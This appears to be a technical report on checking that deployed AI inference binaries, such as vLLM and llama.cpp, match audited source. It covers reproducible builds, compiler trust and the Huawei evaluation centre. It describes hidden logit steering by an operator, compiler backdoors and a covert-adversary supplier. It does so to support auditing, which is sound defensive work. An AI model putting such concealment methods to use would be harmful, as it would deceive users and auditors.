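# Matching Deployed AI Inference Binaries to Audited Source Code

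## What an audit must show, and what a model server is made of

Binary-to-source verification checks that a compiled program corresponds to a particular body of source code. Programmers write source code and reviewers can read it, but a compiler must translate it into machine code before a computer can run it. The resulting file, the binary, is what an organisation installs on its servers, so an auditor who has read every line of the source has not yet examined the program that runs. Buyers of network equipment and government software know this problem well, and it now also arises for inference servers, the programs that load a trained AI model and use it to answer users' requests.

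*BinPro* (Miyani, 2016), a master's thesis from the University of Toronto, describes the usual situation, in which a customer inspects a product's source code but still receives a binary that somebody else compiled. Microsoft lets governments inspect the source of key products through its Government Security Program, and many vendors have similar but less public arrangements with their most cautious customers. Customers could solve the problem by compiling the source themselves, but this is often not an option. The audit agreement may forbid it, doing so may void the warranty, the build may need proprietary tools or licences, and some hardware accepts only binaries that the vendor has signed.

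Source and binary can differ by accident, for example when an engineer builds from last month's version or patches a server without recording the patch. They can also differ because someone intends to deceive. Miyani cites documented backdoors in equipment from Juniper, D-Link and Linksys, and Volkswagen's "defeat device", as signs that even a reputable vendor may ship deceptive code. Sometimes the vendor does not know about the code because a subcontractor or the author of an external library added it.

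The audited source is the exact version of the code, build scripts and dependencies that the auditor examined. The deployed binary is the compiled file that the operator says it has installed on its servers. A reference build is a binary that the auditor, or someone the auditor trusts, compiles from the audited source.

### From source to machine code

Ul Haq and Caballero (2019), in *A Survey of Binary Code Similarity*, set out the standard process. The compiler translates source files into object files of machine code for one type of processor and operating system, and a linker then joins the object files into a single executable or library. Compiler, linker, libraries and settings together make up the toolchain, and a change to any of them can change the output. A very small C function is enough to show the translation:

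```c
int add(int x, int y) {
    return x + y;
}
```

Using the compiler clang at the optimisation setting -O2, gapry (2026), in *Study Notes*, obtained four bytes of machine code for such a function:

```
8d 04 37    leal (%rdi,%rsi), %eax
c3          retq
```

The bytes are on the left, in hexadecimal, and the same instructions are on the right in assembly language, a readable notation. The calling code has already placed x and y in two of the processor's registers, rdi and rsi. The lea instruction is meant for calculating memory addresses, but an address is often the sum of two registers, so lea can also add ordinary numbers. Godbolt (2025) explains in *Addressing the adding situation* that compiler writers like it because it puts the sum in a register of their choice and leaves both inputs intact. The byte 8d stands for lea, 04 and 37 encode the registers, and c3 returns to the caller.

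The names x and y do not appear in those four bytes. The name "add" survives only as a symbol, an entry in a separate table inside the file, and a stripped binary loses its internal names as well. The same source can also give different bytes. At -O0, which turns most optimisation off, clang produced a longer version that fetches one number from memory and then adds the other to it. Different sources can also compile to the same bytes. In *You can't fool the optimiser*, Godbolt (2025) wrote addition in four ways, one of them with a loop, and the compiler reduced all four to the same form before it generated any code.

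A real program contains thousands of functions, and two kinds of diagram describe its structure. A call graph has a node for each function and an arrow from every caller to the functions it calls. A control-flow graph describes the inside of a single function. Its nodes are stretches of code that run straight through, and its arrows are the jumps between them. A toy game in Miyani's thesis shows both. A function named start calls beginner if the player's level is below 5 and advance otherwise, which gives it two outgoing arrows in the call graph and one fork in its control-flow graph. Miyani then added a backdoor to the binary. It compares the player's name with a hidden string and unlocks a secret level if they match. This gives start a third arrow in the binary's call graph, to strcmp, the library function that compares strings. Real programs also call functions through addresses they compute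 while running, so a tool that only reads the file will miss some of the call graph's arrows.

The last tool an auditor needs at this stage is a cryptographic hash function. It turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the common SHA-256), and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that produces the same string. Two files with the same hash are therefore identical for all practical purposes. If the hashes differ, the files differ, but the auditor can't tell from the hashes whether the difference is a date in the header or a backdoor.

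### Four claims about a binary

People say that a binary "matches" its source and may mean any of four things by it.

The simplest kind of match is identical bytes, where the deployed binary and a reference build are the same file. Comparing two hashes takes seconds, and a match is very strong evidence, because whatever the auditor can establish about the reference build then holds for the deployed binary too. This is true even if the operator secretly compiled different source, since the resulting file is the same. But the test fails easily. Ul Haq and Caballero note that compiling the same source twice with the same settings can give two different hashes, because the file's header records the compilation date. In *Levels of Binary Equivalence for the Comparison of Binaries from Alternative Builds*, Dietrich, White and colleagues (2024) compared Java packages built separately by Google,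 Red Hat, Oracle and the original developers. Among 14,156 pairs with equivalent source, 26.49% contained at least one compiled class that differed. In just over half of the differing classes, the table of constants held the same entries in another order, a very minor difference. Identical bytes are easier to get in Java than in C++ or GPU code, because Java compilers leave most optimisation until the program runs.

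Descent is the claim that somebody produced this binary by compiling the audited source. Ron and Monperrus (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, call this provenance. Descent can hold even when the bytes differ from a reference build. The finished file does not record how it was made, so the evidence must be either collected during compilation or inferred afterwards. Ron and Monperrus collect it during compilation by running a small C compiler inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which records each step of a computation and produces a cryptographic proof that this program, given this input, gave this output. A verifier can check the proof without compiling anything. The method worked for 200 random programs and 52 source files from the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and libsodium, but the median random program took about 79 seconds,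 against 0.009 seconds for ordinary compilation. Each proof also covers only the assembly code of a single file, not a linked server.

Inferring a binary's source after the build takes less effort but gives weaker evidence. *BinPro* (Miyani, Huang and Lie, 2017) calculates a score for how similar a binary is to each candidate source. Across ten applications, changing the compiler or optimisation level moved the score by at most 9.4%, less than the smallest gap between a binary's own source and the source of a different program. The score can therefore pick out the right program from a set of different ones. But auditors usually worry about the right program with one function altered, and the experiment did not measure that gap. Ron and Monperrus accordingly class such matching only as evidence of likelihood. Even a binary that does come from clean source can contain a backdoor if someone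 has tampered with the compiler.

A third claim, which Miyani's thesis calls binary accountability, goes function by function: a binary B is accountable to source S if every function b in B matches a non-empty set of functions in S. The definition uses a set because inlining, a compiler optimisation that copies one function's body into another, can put several source functions inside a single binary function. The binary doesn't have to account for all of the source, since a build may properly leave parts out. Miyani ties matching to a model of what backdoors look like: new calls that lead to the operating system, or new branches guarded by a fixed string or number. The model doesn't cover memory bugs planted deliberately for later exploitation, so an accounted-for function can still contain one. Binaries built faithfully from the source can also contain functions that fail to match, because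 compilers insert helper functions that have no counterpart in the source and because optimisation obscures others. On ten applications without backdoors, Miyani's tool accounted for 74% of the binary functions.

Most people probably have semantic equivalence in mind, meaning that the two programs give the same results and effects for every allowed input. It is the most useful of the four claims for anyone who cares what the software does, and the hardest to establish. No general procedure can decide it for arbitrary programs, since such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, and Ul Haq and Caballero report that in practice proving it is feasible only for small pieces of code. A proof also has to state which effects count. For example, they cite as equivalent two instructions that set the register eax to zero, "mov" with the value 0 and "xor" of the register with itself. But "xor"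 also changes the processor's status flags, so the swap is safe only where no later instruction reads those flags.

Equivalence and descent are independent. The standard example is CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves behaviour. Ron and Monperrus point out that the proof covers what the compiler does, but not whether a particular file came from it.

Two questions remain open even if all four claims are true. The first is whether the file the auditor checked is the one running. An operator can hand over a clean binary and run another, and ruling this out takes evidence from the machine itself, such as remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software the machine loaded. The second is whether the audited source is safe. The backdoor in version 1.3.3c of the file server ProFTPD was visible in the source, as code that checked for a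 secret word and then opened a shell with full privileges. A binary compiled faithfully from that source would pass every test above. Imamura (2026) makes the same point about hashes in *Attestable Audit*, following a 2004 argument by Sadeghi and Stüble that a hash identifies a program but guarantees nothing about its behaviour.

### The parts of an inference server

A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, are an ordinary data file that anyone can hash, but the program around them can change what users receive. Before each step of its output, a language model assigns a score, or logit, to every candidate token (a word or piece of a word). The server then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves that adjusting the logits before that draw can replace the model's probabilities with others that an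 operator prefers. Let P(w) be the model's probability for token w, and Q(w) the preferred probability. Adding log(Q(w)/P(w)) to every token's logit multiplies each token's probability by Q(w)/P(w), so the server draws tokens exactly according to Q, provided that Q gives no weight to tokens the model rules out entirely. The weights stay the same. The paper presents such steering as feasible and does not document an operator doing it, but the argument is reason enough to include the whole server in an audit.

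The open-source server vLLM is a convenient example because its parts are public. GitHub counts one fork of the vLLM repository as 88.0% Python, 6.4% CUDA (Nvidia's language for programming graphics processors) and 3.9% C++. The Python is deployed as readable text, which makes it easier to compare with the audited source. But the count excludes the server's external dependencies, where much of the heavy arithmetic happens.

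| Part | Form on the server | What comparing hashes can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Python files | Text | Whether they are the audited files |
| Configuration | Text files, command-line options, environment variables | Whether the files are the audited ones; options and variables need a separate record |
| Model weights | Data files | Whether they are the files that someone evaluated |
| C++ and CUDA extensions | Machine code for the main processor and the GPU | Only whether they equal a published or rebuilt file |
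| Rust frontend | Machine code | Only whether it equals a published or rebuilt file |
| Prebuilt GPU kernels from other projects | GPU code | Only whether they equal that project's release |
| Closed vendor libraries such as Nvidia's cuBLAS | Machine code without public source | Only whether they equal the vendor's release |
| Code that the server compiles when it starts | Cached binary files | Nothing, until the auditor has a reference cache |

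An auditor can check the top three rows without reasoning about compilation. For Python, the auditor hashes each installed file and compares the hash with that of the same file in the audited source. The comparison should run in both directions, because an extra file can change a program's behaviour as much as an altered one. Python also keeps precompiled copies of its modules and may load those instead of the source text, so it is safer to delete the copies and let Python make new ones. The source audit supplies no reference hash for the weights. That hash has to come from whoever tested the model, and it must be for the file actually in use, because converting weights to a lower-precision format changes the bytes.

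Configuration deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. In *Introduction to torch.compile and How It Works with vLLM*, Govedič, Zou and colleagues describe a setting that lets users add their own transformations of the model's computation without changing vLLM's source. These transformations can replace one GPU kernel (a small program that does part of the model's arithmetic) with another. In vLLM's *rust frontend* guide, the launch command for Apple hardware uses an environment variable to specify where the frontend program is located. Such a variable can make a server start a binary that nobody has inspected, even if all the server's Python files pass a hash check.

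The compiled parts need the heavier methods. Developers keep the C++ and CUDA source in a directory named csrc, and the build turns it into libraries such as _C.abi3.so and _moe_C.abi3.so, as the sample build in vLLM's *Incremental Compilation Workflow* shows. Anyone can compare these libraries with those in the project's published package. A match shows that the operator installed the project's file. It does not show that the project's build machine compiled that file from the audited source, and the operator cannot establish that.

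Deciding what counts as the audited source takes some work for vLLM. According to its *GPU* installation guide, the project publishes packages for several versions of CUDA, so a single version of the source has several legitimate binaries. The compiled kernels may also not work with a different build of PyTorch, the underlying machine-learning library, even when the PyTorch version number is the same. Before compiling, the build fetches the source of CUTLASS, Nvidia's open library of matrix routines, from GitHub, so an auditor who has read only the vLLM repository has not read all the code that goes into the binary.

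Library versions affect results as well as compatibility. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran models repeatedly on vLLM and a second inference library. Except for some models in integer formats, outputs were bit-for-bit identical when the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size were all fixed. Major updates to the kernel libraries shifted the models' internal values by 1 to 5%, so the vLLM version alone does not fully describe a server.

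Some of the code does not exist until the server starts. vLLM passes the model to torch.compile, a part of PyTorch that traces the model's operations and generates optimised kernels for them, many in a language called Triton. For matrix multiplication, torch.compile chooses among cuBLAS, CUTLASS and Triton. Triton compiles its kernels on the machine, separately for each process, according to Red Hat's *skip the jitters fast trusted model kernels with oci caching* (2026). The server can also download and compile kernels from another project, FlashInfer, at startup if the operator has not installed them beforehand. vLLM's *torch compile* documentation guarantees that all torch.compile work finishes before the server accepts its first request, so an auditor could copy the complete generated code from the cache at that point. By default the cache holds binary files, but a setting saves it in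 a form that people can inspect.

### Untidy operators and dishonest suppliers

The value of these checks depends on what kind of operator the auditor might face. The easier case is an honest operator with a disorderly build. In vLLM, for example, developers who change only Python code can skip compilation and let the installer download precompiled libraries for the matching version of the source. If no package exists for that version, the installer tries up to 20 earlier versions until it finds one. It stops if the C++ source has changed in between, but only gives a warning if the Rust source has. An honest server can therefore run Python from one version with a Rust frontend from an older one, and an auditor will find a mismatch even though the operator has done nothing wrong.

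The harder case is a supplier who would conceal a change. Cankaya models this supplier as a covert adversary, a concept from cryptography. Such a party complies with monitoring only when detection is likely and otherwise exploits any gaps in it. Cankaya lists unreported changes to inference software among the adversary's possible moves. Imamura assumes that a developer may present forged or outdated certificates, or combine a genuine certificate for one version with the code of another.

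The same result means different things in the two cases. Miyani's tool, for example, accounted for 74% of functions. If the operator is honest, the remaining quarter probably consists of functions that the optimiser changed beyond recognition, and an auditor short of time might reasonably sample a few. A supplier with something to hide would put it in that quarter. Miyani's rule is that a human examines every remaining function. This takes a lot of work, but it is hard to avoid with such a supplier.

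Similarity scores lose value for a related reason. Many of the techniques come from malware detection, where a good detector ignores small changes because malware authors make them to escape notice. Dietrich and colleagues observe that an auditor comparing two builds of the same source needs the opposite, because any difference is suspicious until something in the build environments explains it. They also warn that copying the supplier's build environment closely makes identical bytes more likely, but if that environment contains a compromised compiler, the copy may contain it too, and both builds will then have the same backdoor. An independent compiler could expose the tampering, but it would also introduce many benign differences.

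A supplier may also commission many audits and publish only the favourable ones. Imamura recommends that the party relying on the result specify which audits it requires, and with what settings, instead of accepting whichever the supplier presents.

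## Rebuilding the audited source and comparing the bytes

An auditor can match the bytes only if compiling the audited source produces a file identical to the operator's. This requires a reproducible build, which *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) defines as one whose output any party can recreate bit for bit from the same source, build environment and build instructions. Levsen has worked on reproducible builds since 2014 for Debian, a free Linux distribution with tens of thousands of packages, and much of what people know about them comes from that effort.

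### The procedure

The auditor first identifies the source commit, the recorded state of the repository from which the binary was built. A version number does not reliably identify it, because the number usually leads to a commit through a tag, a label that developers can move. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that coordinates much of this work, describes a study in which Li, Jiang and colleagues traced 2,984 packages from PyPI, the public registry for Python, back to their commits. Following tags, the usual method, worked for about 85% of them. Signed build records can also name the wrong commit. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, tried to rebuild version 1.5.2 of the package freezegun with a tool that took the commit from such a record. The record named the commit that had started the release process, but a later commit had raised the version number, so the build succeeded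 but produced version 1.5.1.

The auditor also needs the exact version and hash of every dependency, including the dependencies of dependencies. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (vLLM, 2026) describes a test that could pass on Monday and crash on Wednesday with no relevant change to vLLM's own code, because the build had automatically picked up a new version of FlashInfer, one of vLLM's kernel libraries. The project's test system now locks its dependencies. Without such a lock, two people who build the same vLLM commit a few days apart can get different programs.

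The toolchain has to match as well. Debian's build machines record the tool and library versions used for each package in a .buildinfo file, so anyone can install the same versions and repeat the build. An auditor should ask the operator for an equivalent record. For GPU code, the record must cover two compilers, because NVIDIA's compiler driver, nvcc, forwards all non-CUDA steps to a separate C++ compiler. A container image, which packages a complete set of tools and libraries, is a convenient way to supply them.

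The auditor then builds twice and compares the two reference builds before looking at the deployed binary. If they differ, the build is unstable, and an honest operator's file would probably fail the comparison too. If they agree and the deployed binary still differs, the operator used different source, tools or conditions, or somebody changed the file afterwards. It helps to vary conditions such as the clock, the directory and the number of processors between the two builds, because this reveals which of them affect the output. Debian runs one service that varies the conditions to find weaknesses, and another that repeats the original conditions as closely as it can and compares the result with the package Debian distributes.

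The last step is to explain every difference that remains, and it usually takes the most time.

### Why honest builds differ

*SoK* (2025), a survey of research on reproducibility, names timestamps, build paths and general randomness as the causes with the most impact in compiled languages. Levsen's list of common causes has "timestamps" six times before any other entry. The table gives the usual causes and the remedy for each.

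| Cause | How it changes the file | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A tool writes the current date into a header, archive or version string | Set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, an environment variable that many tools read instead of the clock |
| File paths | Debugging data and error messages contain the name of the build directory | Build in the same directory, or tell the compiler to replace the start of each path with fixed text |
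| File order | The file system lists files in no fixed order, and the linker or archiver keeps the order it receives | Sort the list first |
| Parallel builds | Steps finish in a different order each time, and a later step combines their results as they arrive | Combine results in a fixed order; run one step at a time to confirm the cause |
| Signatures | The supplier's private key adds data that nobody else can produce | Remove the signature from a copy, compare the rest, and check the signature separately |
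| Profile-guided optimisation | The compiler arranges the code according to measurements from a trial run, which vary | Keep the measurement file and treat it as part of the audited source |
| The build machine's processor | The compiler uses whatever instructions that processor supports | Name the target processor explicitly |

Some of these are harder to remove than they appear in the table. The Linux kernel documentation's *Reproducible builds* page lists three places where the kernel embeds timestamps, including its version string and the dates on files in its built-in start-up file system. SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH helps an auditor only if it is set to the date the operator used. If the operator never set it, the auditor can often read the date from the deployed binary and rebuild with it.

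Reproducible Builds (2025) relayed a report that the build tools ninja and samurai order some steps by memory address, so the order can change from run to run. The project maintains disorderfs, a file system that deliberately returns unpredictable results to programs, to expose such problems.

Profile-guided optimisation is the cause of mismatched bytes most likely to prevent an auditor from reproducing the binary at all. The compiler uses measurements from a trial run to decide which functions to inline and where to put them, so a slightly different run can change machine code throughout the program. If the operator has deleted the measurement file, nobody can recreate the binary from the source alone.

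### A mismatch traced to its cause

llama.cpp, an open-source inference program written in C++, provides a small real example. In September 2025 Lamb (2025), in *Bug#1113813*, reported that Debian's package of it did not build reproducibly. The evidence came from diffoscope, a comparison tool from the Reproducible Builds project. As Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, explain, diffoscope unpacks archives inside archives and then compares each file with a method suited to its type. Here it opened the package, found a compressed manual page for the benchmarking program llama-bench, decompressed it and compared the text:

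```
-(default: 16)
+(default: 12)
```

The line gives the program's default number of threads, which depends on the machine's processors. The build had copied that number into the manual. Lamb found the source code that puts the number into the help text and wrote a patch to use a placeholder instead. The program still works out the real default when it runs.

The manual page still differed after Debian adopted the patch. In January 2026, Kastner (2026) found in *Bug#1113813* that the patch had changed the code that the other programs share for reading command-line options, while llama-bench has its own. Lamb had identified the cause correctly but fixed it in the wrong place. A plausible explanation for a difference therefore needs to be tested by removing the suspected cause, rebuilding and checking whether the difference goes away.

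A patch like this suits a distribution, but an auditor has reason to avoid it because patched source is no longer the audited source. It is better to recreate the operator's build conditions. If the deployed package contains a processor count of 16, the auditor can build on a machine with 16 processors. If the hashes then match, the processor count explains the whole difference.

llama.cpp also had a cause that affected the machine code itself. Its build used the compiler setting -march=native, which allows every instruction that the build machine's processor supports, so different machines produced different binaries. In January 2025 the project accepted a change by bmwiedemann (2025), in *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted*, that turns the setting off by default whenever SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH is present. An operator who compiles for speed may well leave it on. The auditor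 would then see differences all over the program, all of them harmless, and would find it very hard to spot a malicious one among them.

### How often rebuilds match

Debian has made most of its packages reproducible through years of sustained work. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), the first mass rebuild in September 2013 found 24% of packages reproducible, and fixes to a few widely shared tools raised that to 67% by January 2014. In October 2025 Reproducible Builds recorded 96.3% for "forky", Debian's next release, on standard 64-bit PC processors, in tests that vary the conditions. Levsen reports that the stricter comparison with distributed packages gave 97.2% in May 2026, but only 91.1% for one of the less common processor types. That month Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the next release would no longer accept new packages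 that cannot be reproduced, or new versions of packages that were once reproducible but no longer are. Levsen argues that the last few per cent are "a political decision and nothing technical".

Malka and colleagues measured a larger collection, the packages of the Nix package manager. Nix requires each package to declare everything its build uses and hides the rest of the machine from the build. Across 709,816 package builds from snapshots taken between 2017 and 2023, more than 99% still compiled, and between 69% and 91% gave identical bytes, depending on the snapshot. Build dates caused about 15% of the mismatches, a smaller share than one would expect from Levsen's list. This may be because Nix's standard build scripts already set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, so the count includes only the dates that this setting failed to fix.

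A build that was once reproducible may also stop being so. Reproducible Builds describes a study in which Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, had once confirmed as reproducible. Only 83% still built, and 94% of those gave the same bytes, so about 78% of the original set was still reproducible. Missing dependencies accounted for 76% of the failed builds. An auditor should therefore save copies of every dependency during the audit, because some may have disappeared by the time anyone questions the result.

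The results for PyPI are far worse. Dietrich and White ran two automatic rebuilding tools on 10,449 releases that contain only Python. The tools built 68.0% and 56.5% of them, and 15.4% and 19.1% of the resulting wheels (installable package files) were identical to the published ones. So each tool reproduced only about a tenth of the releases. Most of the differences were in descriptive files, for example in the line that records which packaging tool made the wheel. Each wheel also contains a list of the hashes of its other files, so a difference in any of those files also changes the list.

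Dietrich and White's own tool, daleq4py, removes known harmless kinds of difference and compares what is left. Among rebuilds whose Python source matched the published files, it established equivalence for 60.2% with one rebuilding tool and 78.9% with the other. This is a weaker result than identical bytes, because it relies on every removal rule being safe. The rules are fairly easy to defend for Python source, where the tool may ignore only comments and layout. Nobody has an equally short list of harmless differences for optimised machine code.

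An auditor of a private inference server should expect a lower rate than Debian's. Debian controls its whole toolchain, and its contributors have fixed 4,347 bugs related to reproducibility. A company that has never tried to repeat its own builds may find that it can't, as Huawei did under British inspection.

### PyTorch, vLLM, llama.cpp and the CUDA compiler

The PyPI figures do not cover the programs most relevant to this report. Dietrich and White left out 1,731 releases with compiled components because neither rebuilding tool can build them, and both PyTorch and vLLM contain such components. The evidence for inference software consists of individual tests and bug reports.

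The results are fairly encouraging for code that runs on ordinary processors. The test history in Reproducible Builds' *pytorch* shows that Debian's package of PyTorch 2.6.0 built reproducibly on 64-bit PC processors in March 2025. XNNPACK, a library of neural-network routines, passed a similar test that September, according to Reproducible Builds. These results are for Debian's own packages and do not carry over to the CUDA packages that PyTorch's developers publish. In late 2025, Debian (2025) listed one version of llama.cpp as reproducible on 64-bit ARM processors but not on PC processors. Given the bug in the manual page, the ARM build may have passed only because both build machines had the same number of processors.

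CUDA code is harder to reproduce exactly. In *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user compiled the same four-line file twice with nvcc from CUDA 12.6 and got two different hashes. The file defined one constant inside an anonymous namespace, a C++ construct that keeps a name private to its file. nvcc generates a longer internal name for such a constant, and the last digits of that name changed on each run. The output became stable when the user removed the namespace, and the user reported the bug to NVIDIA. Stripping both compiled files would probably remove this difference from the CPU code, but names inside the embedded GPU code might need separate treatment. C++ programmers use anonymous namespaces routinely, so one small defect like this can change the hash of a large library.

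Nobody appears to have published a byte-for-byte rebuild test of vLLM's compiled libraries, though the project has some of the necessary parts. vLLM publishes a wheel for every commit on its main branch, built in a container, so an auditor has a file to compare with even if the operator runs an unreleased version. The container recipe, which a user copied into the forum thread *How to build vllm docker image for different CUDA version*, lets builders supply their own base images. A comment in the recipe lists hermetic builds, which are cut off from outside downloads, as one use for this. A successful rebuild would tie vLLM's published libraries to the public source.

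Compilers used during the build have their own dependencies. Chainguard, a security company, rebuilds open-source packages from source. Its *This Shit is Hard* describes the work needed for Triton, which requires LLVM compiler tools built from one specific commit. The build discards those tools at the end, so an inventory of the finished server would not list them.

For now, a byte match is a realistic aim for a llama.cpp server running on CPUs, if the operator has kept good records. For a CUDA server such as vLLM, the auditor should still try for a match because success would save a lot of work, but will probably need other methods for at least some of the libraries. Even a complete match would not cover the kernels the server compiles at startup.

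### What a match assumes about the compiler

When the hashes match, nobody has to trust the operator's build machine. Malka and colleagues point out that several independent parties can each run the build and compare results, so an attacker would have to compromise more than one of them. But if they all use the same compiler, a flaw in it can affect every build.

Ken Thompson described this problem in 1984, in his Turing Award lecture. A compiler is itself a program, built by an earlier compiler. Suppose a compiler binary has been corrupted so that it adds a backdoor to a certain program and passes on the corruption whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The source code of the program and the compiler can both be clean, because the corruption now survives only in the compiler binary. Reading the source will not reveal it, and neither will a rebuild with the same compiler. Malka, Sharma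 and colleagues (2026) showed in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* that the problem extends beyond compilers to other utilities that a build relies on.

David Wheeler published a reply in 2005 and developed it in a doctoral thesis in 2009. The method, diverse double-compiling, tests a suspect compiler with the help of an unrelated one. Let s be the source code of the suspect compiler, A its binary, and T the second compiler. The auditor first checks that A, when it compiles s, produces A again. Then there are three steps:

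1. Compile s with T, which gives a new compiler, B1.
2. Compile s with B1, which gives B2.
3. Compare B2 with A byte for byte.

B1 and A will have different bytes because T and A generate machine code differently. But if A is a faithful translation of s, as B1 is, the two should produce the same output from the same input. B2, the result of compiling s with B1, should therefore match the result of compiling s with A, which is A itself. If A contains something that did not come from s, B2 will lack it and the comparison will fail.

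T has to translate s correctly and must not contain a corruption that affects s in the same way as one in A. It can otherwise be a poor compiler, or even a corrupted one. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, which becomes less likely the less they have in common. The method also needs the compiler to build reproducibly, because otherwise B2 and A could differ even without tampering. A match shows that the compiler binary corresponds to its source, but somebody still has to read that source, which is an enormous job for a modern compiler.

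For an inference server, diverse double-compiling could check the C++ compiler, since GCC and clang are both open source. It cannot check nvcc in the same way, because the technique needs the compiler's full source, which NVIDIA does not publish. An auditor can either trust NVIDIA's compiler or examine the GPU code it produces.

### A proof instead of a rebuild

Sometimes the person who needs assurance cannot run the build, because the operator won't release the source or the environment is too hard to recreate. Ron and Monperrus's zero-knowledge compilation could then replace the rebuild.

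The operator and verifier first agree on a compiler. The prototype uses ChibiCC, a teaching compiler of about 10,000 lines, and identifies it by a hash of its code and data. While the operator compiles the source, the zero-knowledge virtual machine expresses every instruction, register change and memory access as equations that only a correct run can satisfy. This produces a receipt containing the proof, the hash of the source file and the resulting assembly code. The verifier hashes the source, compares the hash with the one in the receipt, and checks that the proof belongs to the agreed compiler. Ron and Monperrus tried substituting the compiler, changing the source, changing the output and reusing a proof with different source. Verification correctly failed every time.

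Despite the name, the prototype does not keep the source secret, because its verifier needs the source in order to hash it. Ron and Monperrus say that secrecy is an optional feature of the underlying technology and that their method does not depend on it. But the receipt contains only the hash of the source, so an auditor could read the source in confidence and publish its hash, and a customer could check the receipt against that hash without seeing any code. The operator would also have to turn on the secrecy feature so that the proof does not reveal any of the code.

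Even for small files, proofs took up to 979 seconds to generate, while ordinary compilation took at most a tenth of a second, and the largest receipt was over 100 megabytes. The largest program tested was 83 kilobytes of randomly generated C. The largest real files were about 9 kilobytes from OpenSSL and 20 from libsodium. Ron and Monperrus chose files that ChibiCC could handle, which excluded any with inline assembly or complex macros. Checking a proof took about 49 seconds almost regardless of size. That is thousands of times longer than compiling a typical file, so an auditor who already has the source and the compiler would do better to rebuild.

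Proving time grew roughly in line with the size of the source, so larger programs may become practical as the technology gets faster. An inference server would also need proofs for an optimising C++ compiler, nvcc, and the assembler and linker that turn assembly code into a finished binary, none of which the prototype includes. Thompson's argument applies here too, because a corrupted compiler that both sides have agreed on still produces valid proofs.

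## Two attempts at national scale: Huawei in the UK and TikTok in the US

Huawei and TikTok have both opened their source code to outsiders because governments feared Chinese influence over their products. Someone also had to check that the inspected code was the code in use. British auditors tried to rebuild Huawei's network software and compare the result with Huawei's own binaries. TikTok proposed that Oracle, an American cloud company, inspect the app's source code and then compile the app from it.

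### The centre in Banbury

Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network. In 2010 the company and the government agreed to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury to look for vulnerabilities in the Huawei equipment British operators used. According to *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015), Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but its staff needed the clearance that intelligence officers hold, and their primary obligation was to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Because this arrangement created a conflict of interest, Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year, and in 2014 the government added the Oversight Board, with a senior GCHQ official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy. GCHQ's role later passed to its National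 Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

HCSEC wanted to show that the binaries in British networks were built from the source code it had examined. Its test for this was called binary equivalence. The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2019 report defined the term as being able to build a product from source at HCSEC and get a binary "equivalent to (not necessarily identical to)" the version that Huawei's developers in China had released. The NCSC expected any remaining differences to be easy to explain.

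This standard is looser and more practical than matching hashes, but the auditor must judge which differences are harmless, and a telephone exchange has many places where differences can arise.

### From one repeatable build to eight

HCSEC first tried to demonstrate binary equivalence in 2011 but failed because it did not have all the source. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), a team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting and sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. The Board nevertheless concluded in its first report and in its *Annual Report 2016* (2016) that the risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". HCSEC's staff were finding real vulnerabilities in those years, which was useful regardless of whether the builds matched. But nobody had yet shown that the equipment in the networks ran code built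 from the source they were reading.

In December 2016 Huawei promised to hand over the full code and the build environments. It redelivered its source packages in 2017, three months early, and HCSEC noticed that all the new packages contained more code than the old ones.

The builds were harder to fix. Huawei's developers analysed four products from different product groups and found that none had reproducible builds. After considerable work on both sides, one of the four could be built repeatedly from source to the released version. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) forecast that the other three would follow within months and every remaining product by mid-2020. The Board wrote that until then it could offer only "limited assurance".

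A year later, the forecast had proved wrong. Only one product, a piece of broadband equipment, had a repeatable build, and no operator could install it because it depended on versions of other components that British networks did not have. Huawei had delivered binaries for the other three products, from its 4G base station, mobile core and optical transmission ranges, but HCSEC had not finished checking any of them and had not begun work on the optical one.

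HCSEC had meanwhile looked for the underlying causes. The HCSEC Oversight Board published a list of them in 2019, and it's worth going through because any private company might have the same problems:

- **Build machines.** The virtual machines were not clean when a build started. Many held old source code and leftovers from earlier builds, and a compiler can easily pick up a leftover file in place of the one the auditor has read.
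- **Tools.** Engineers had installed some tools several times over in the same environment. Many were long out of support. Some gave different output from the same input, or changed how they optimised code according to environment variables.
- **Source management.** Products contained several copies and versions of the same component. Components with the same version number differed significantly, and some went back to an older version when the product as a whole moved to a newer one.

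The last item undermines an audit even before compilation, because a reviewer who has read one copy of a component can't assume that the next copy with the same number contains the same code. The Board concluded that, until Huawei repaired its build process, nobody could be confident that the source HCSEC examined was precisely what ran in British networks. It also questioned whether the equivalence programme was worth continuing. HCSEC and the NCSC thought the effort would be better spent designing a build process from scratch.

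The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference caused the defects. On that view, Huawei was untidy rather than dishonest, but it would have been very hard to distinguish from a dishonest supplier with the same build process.

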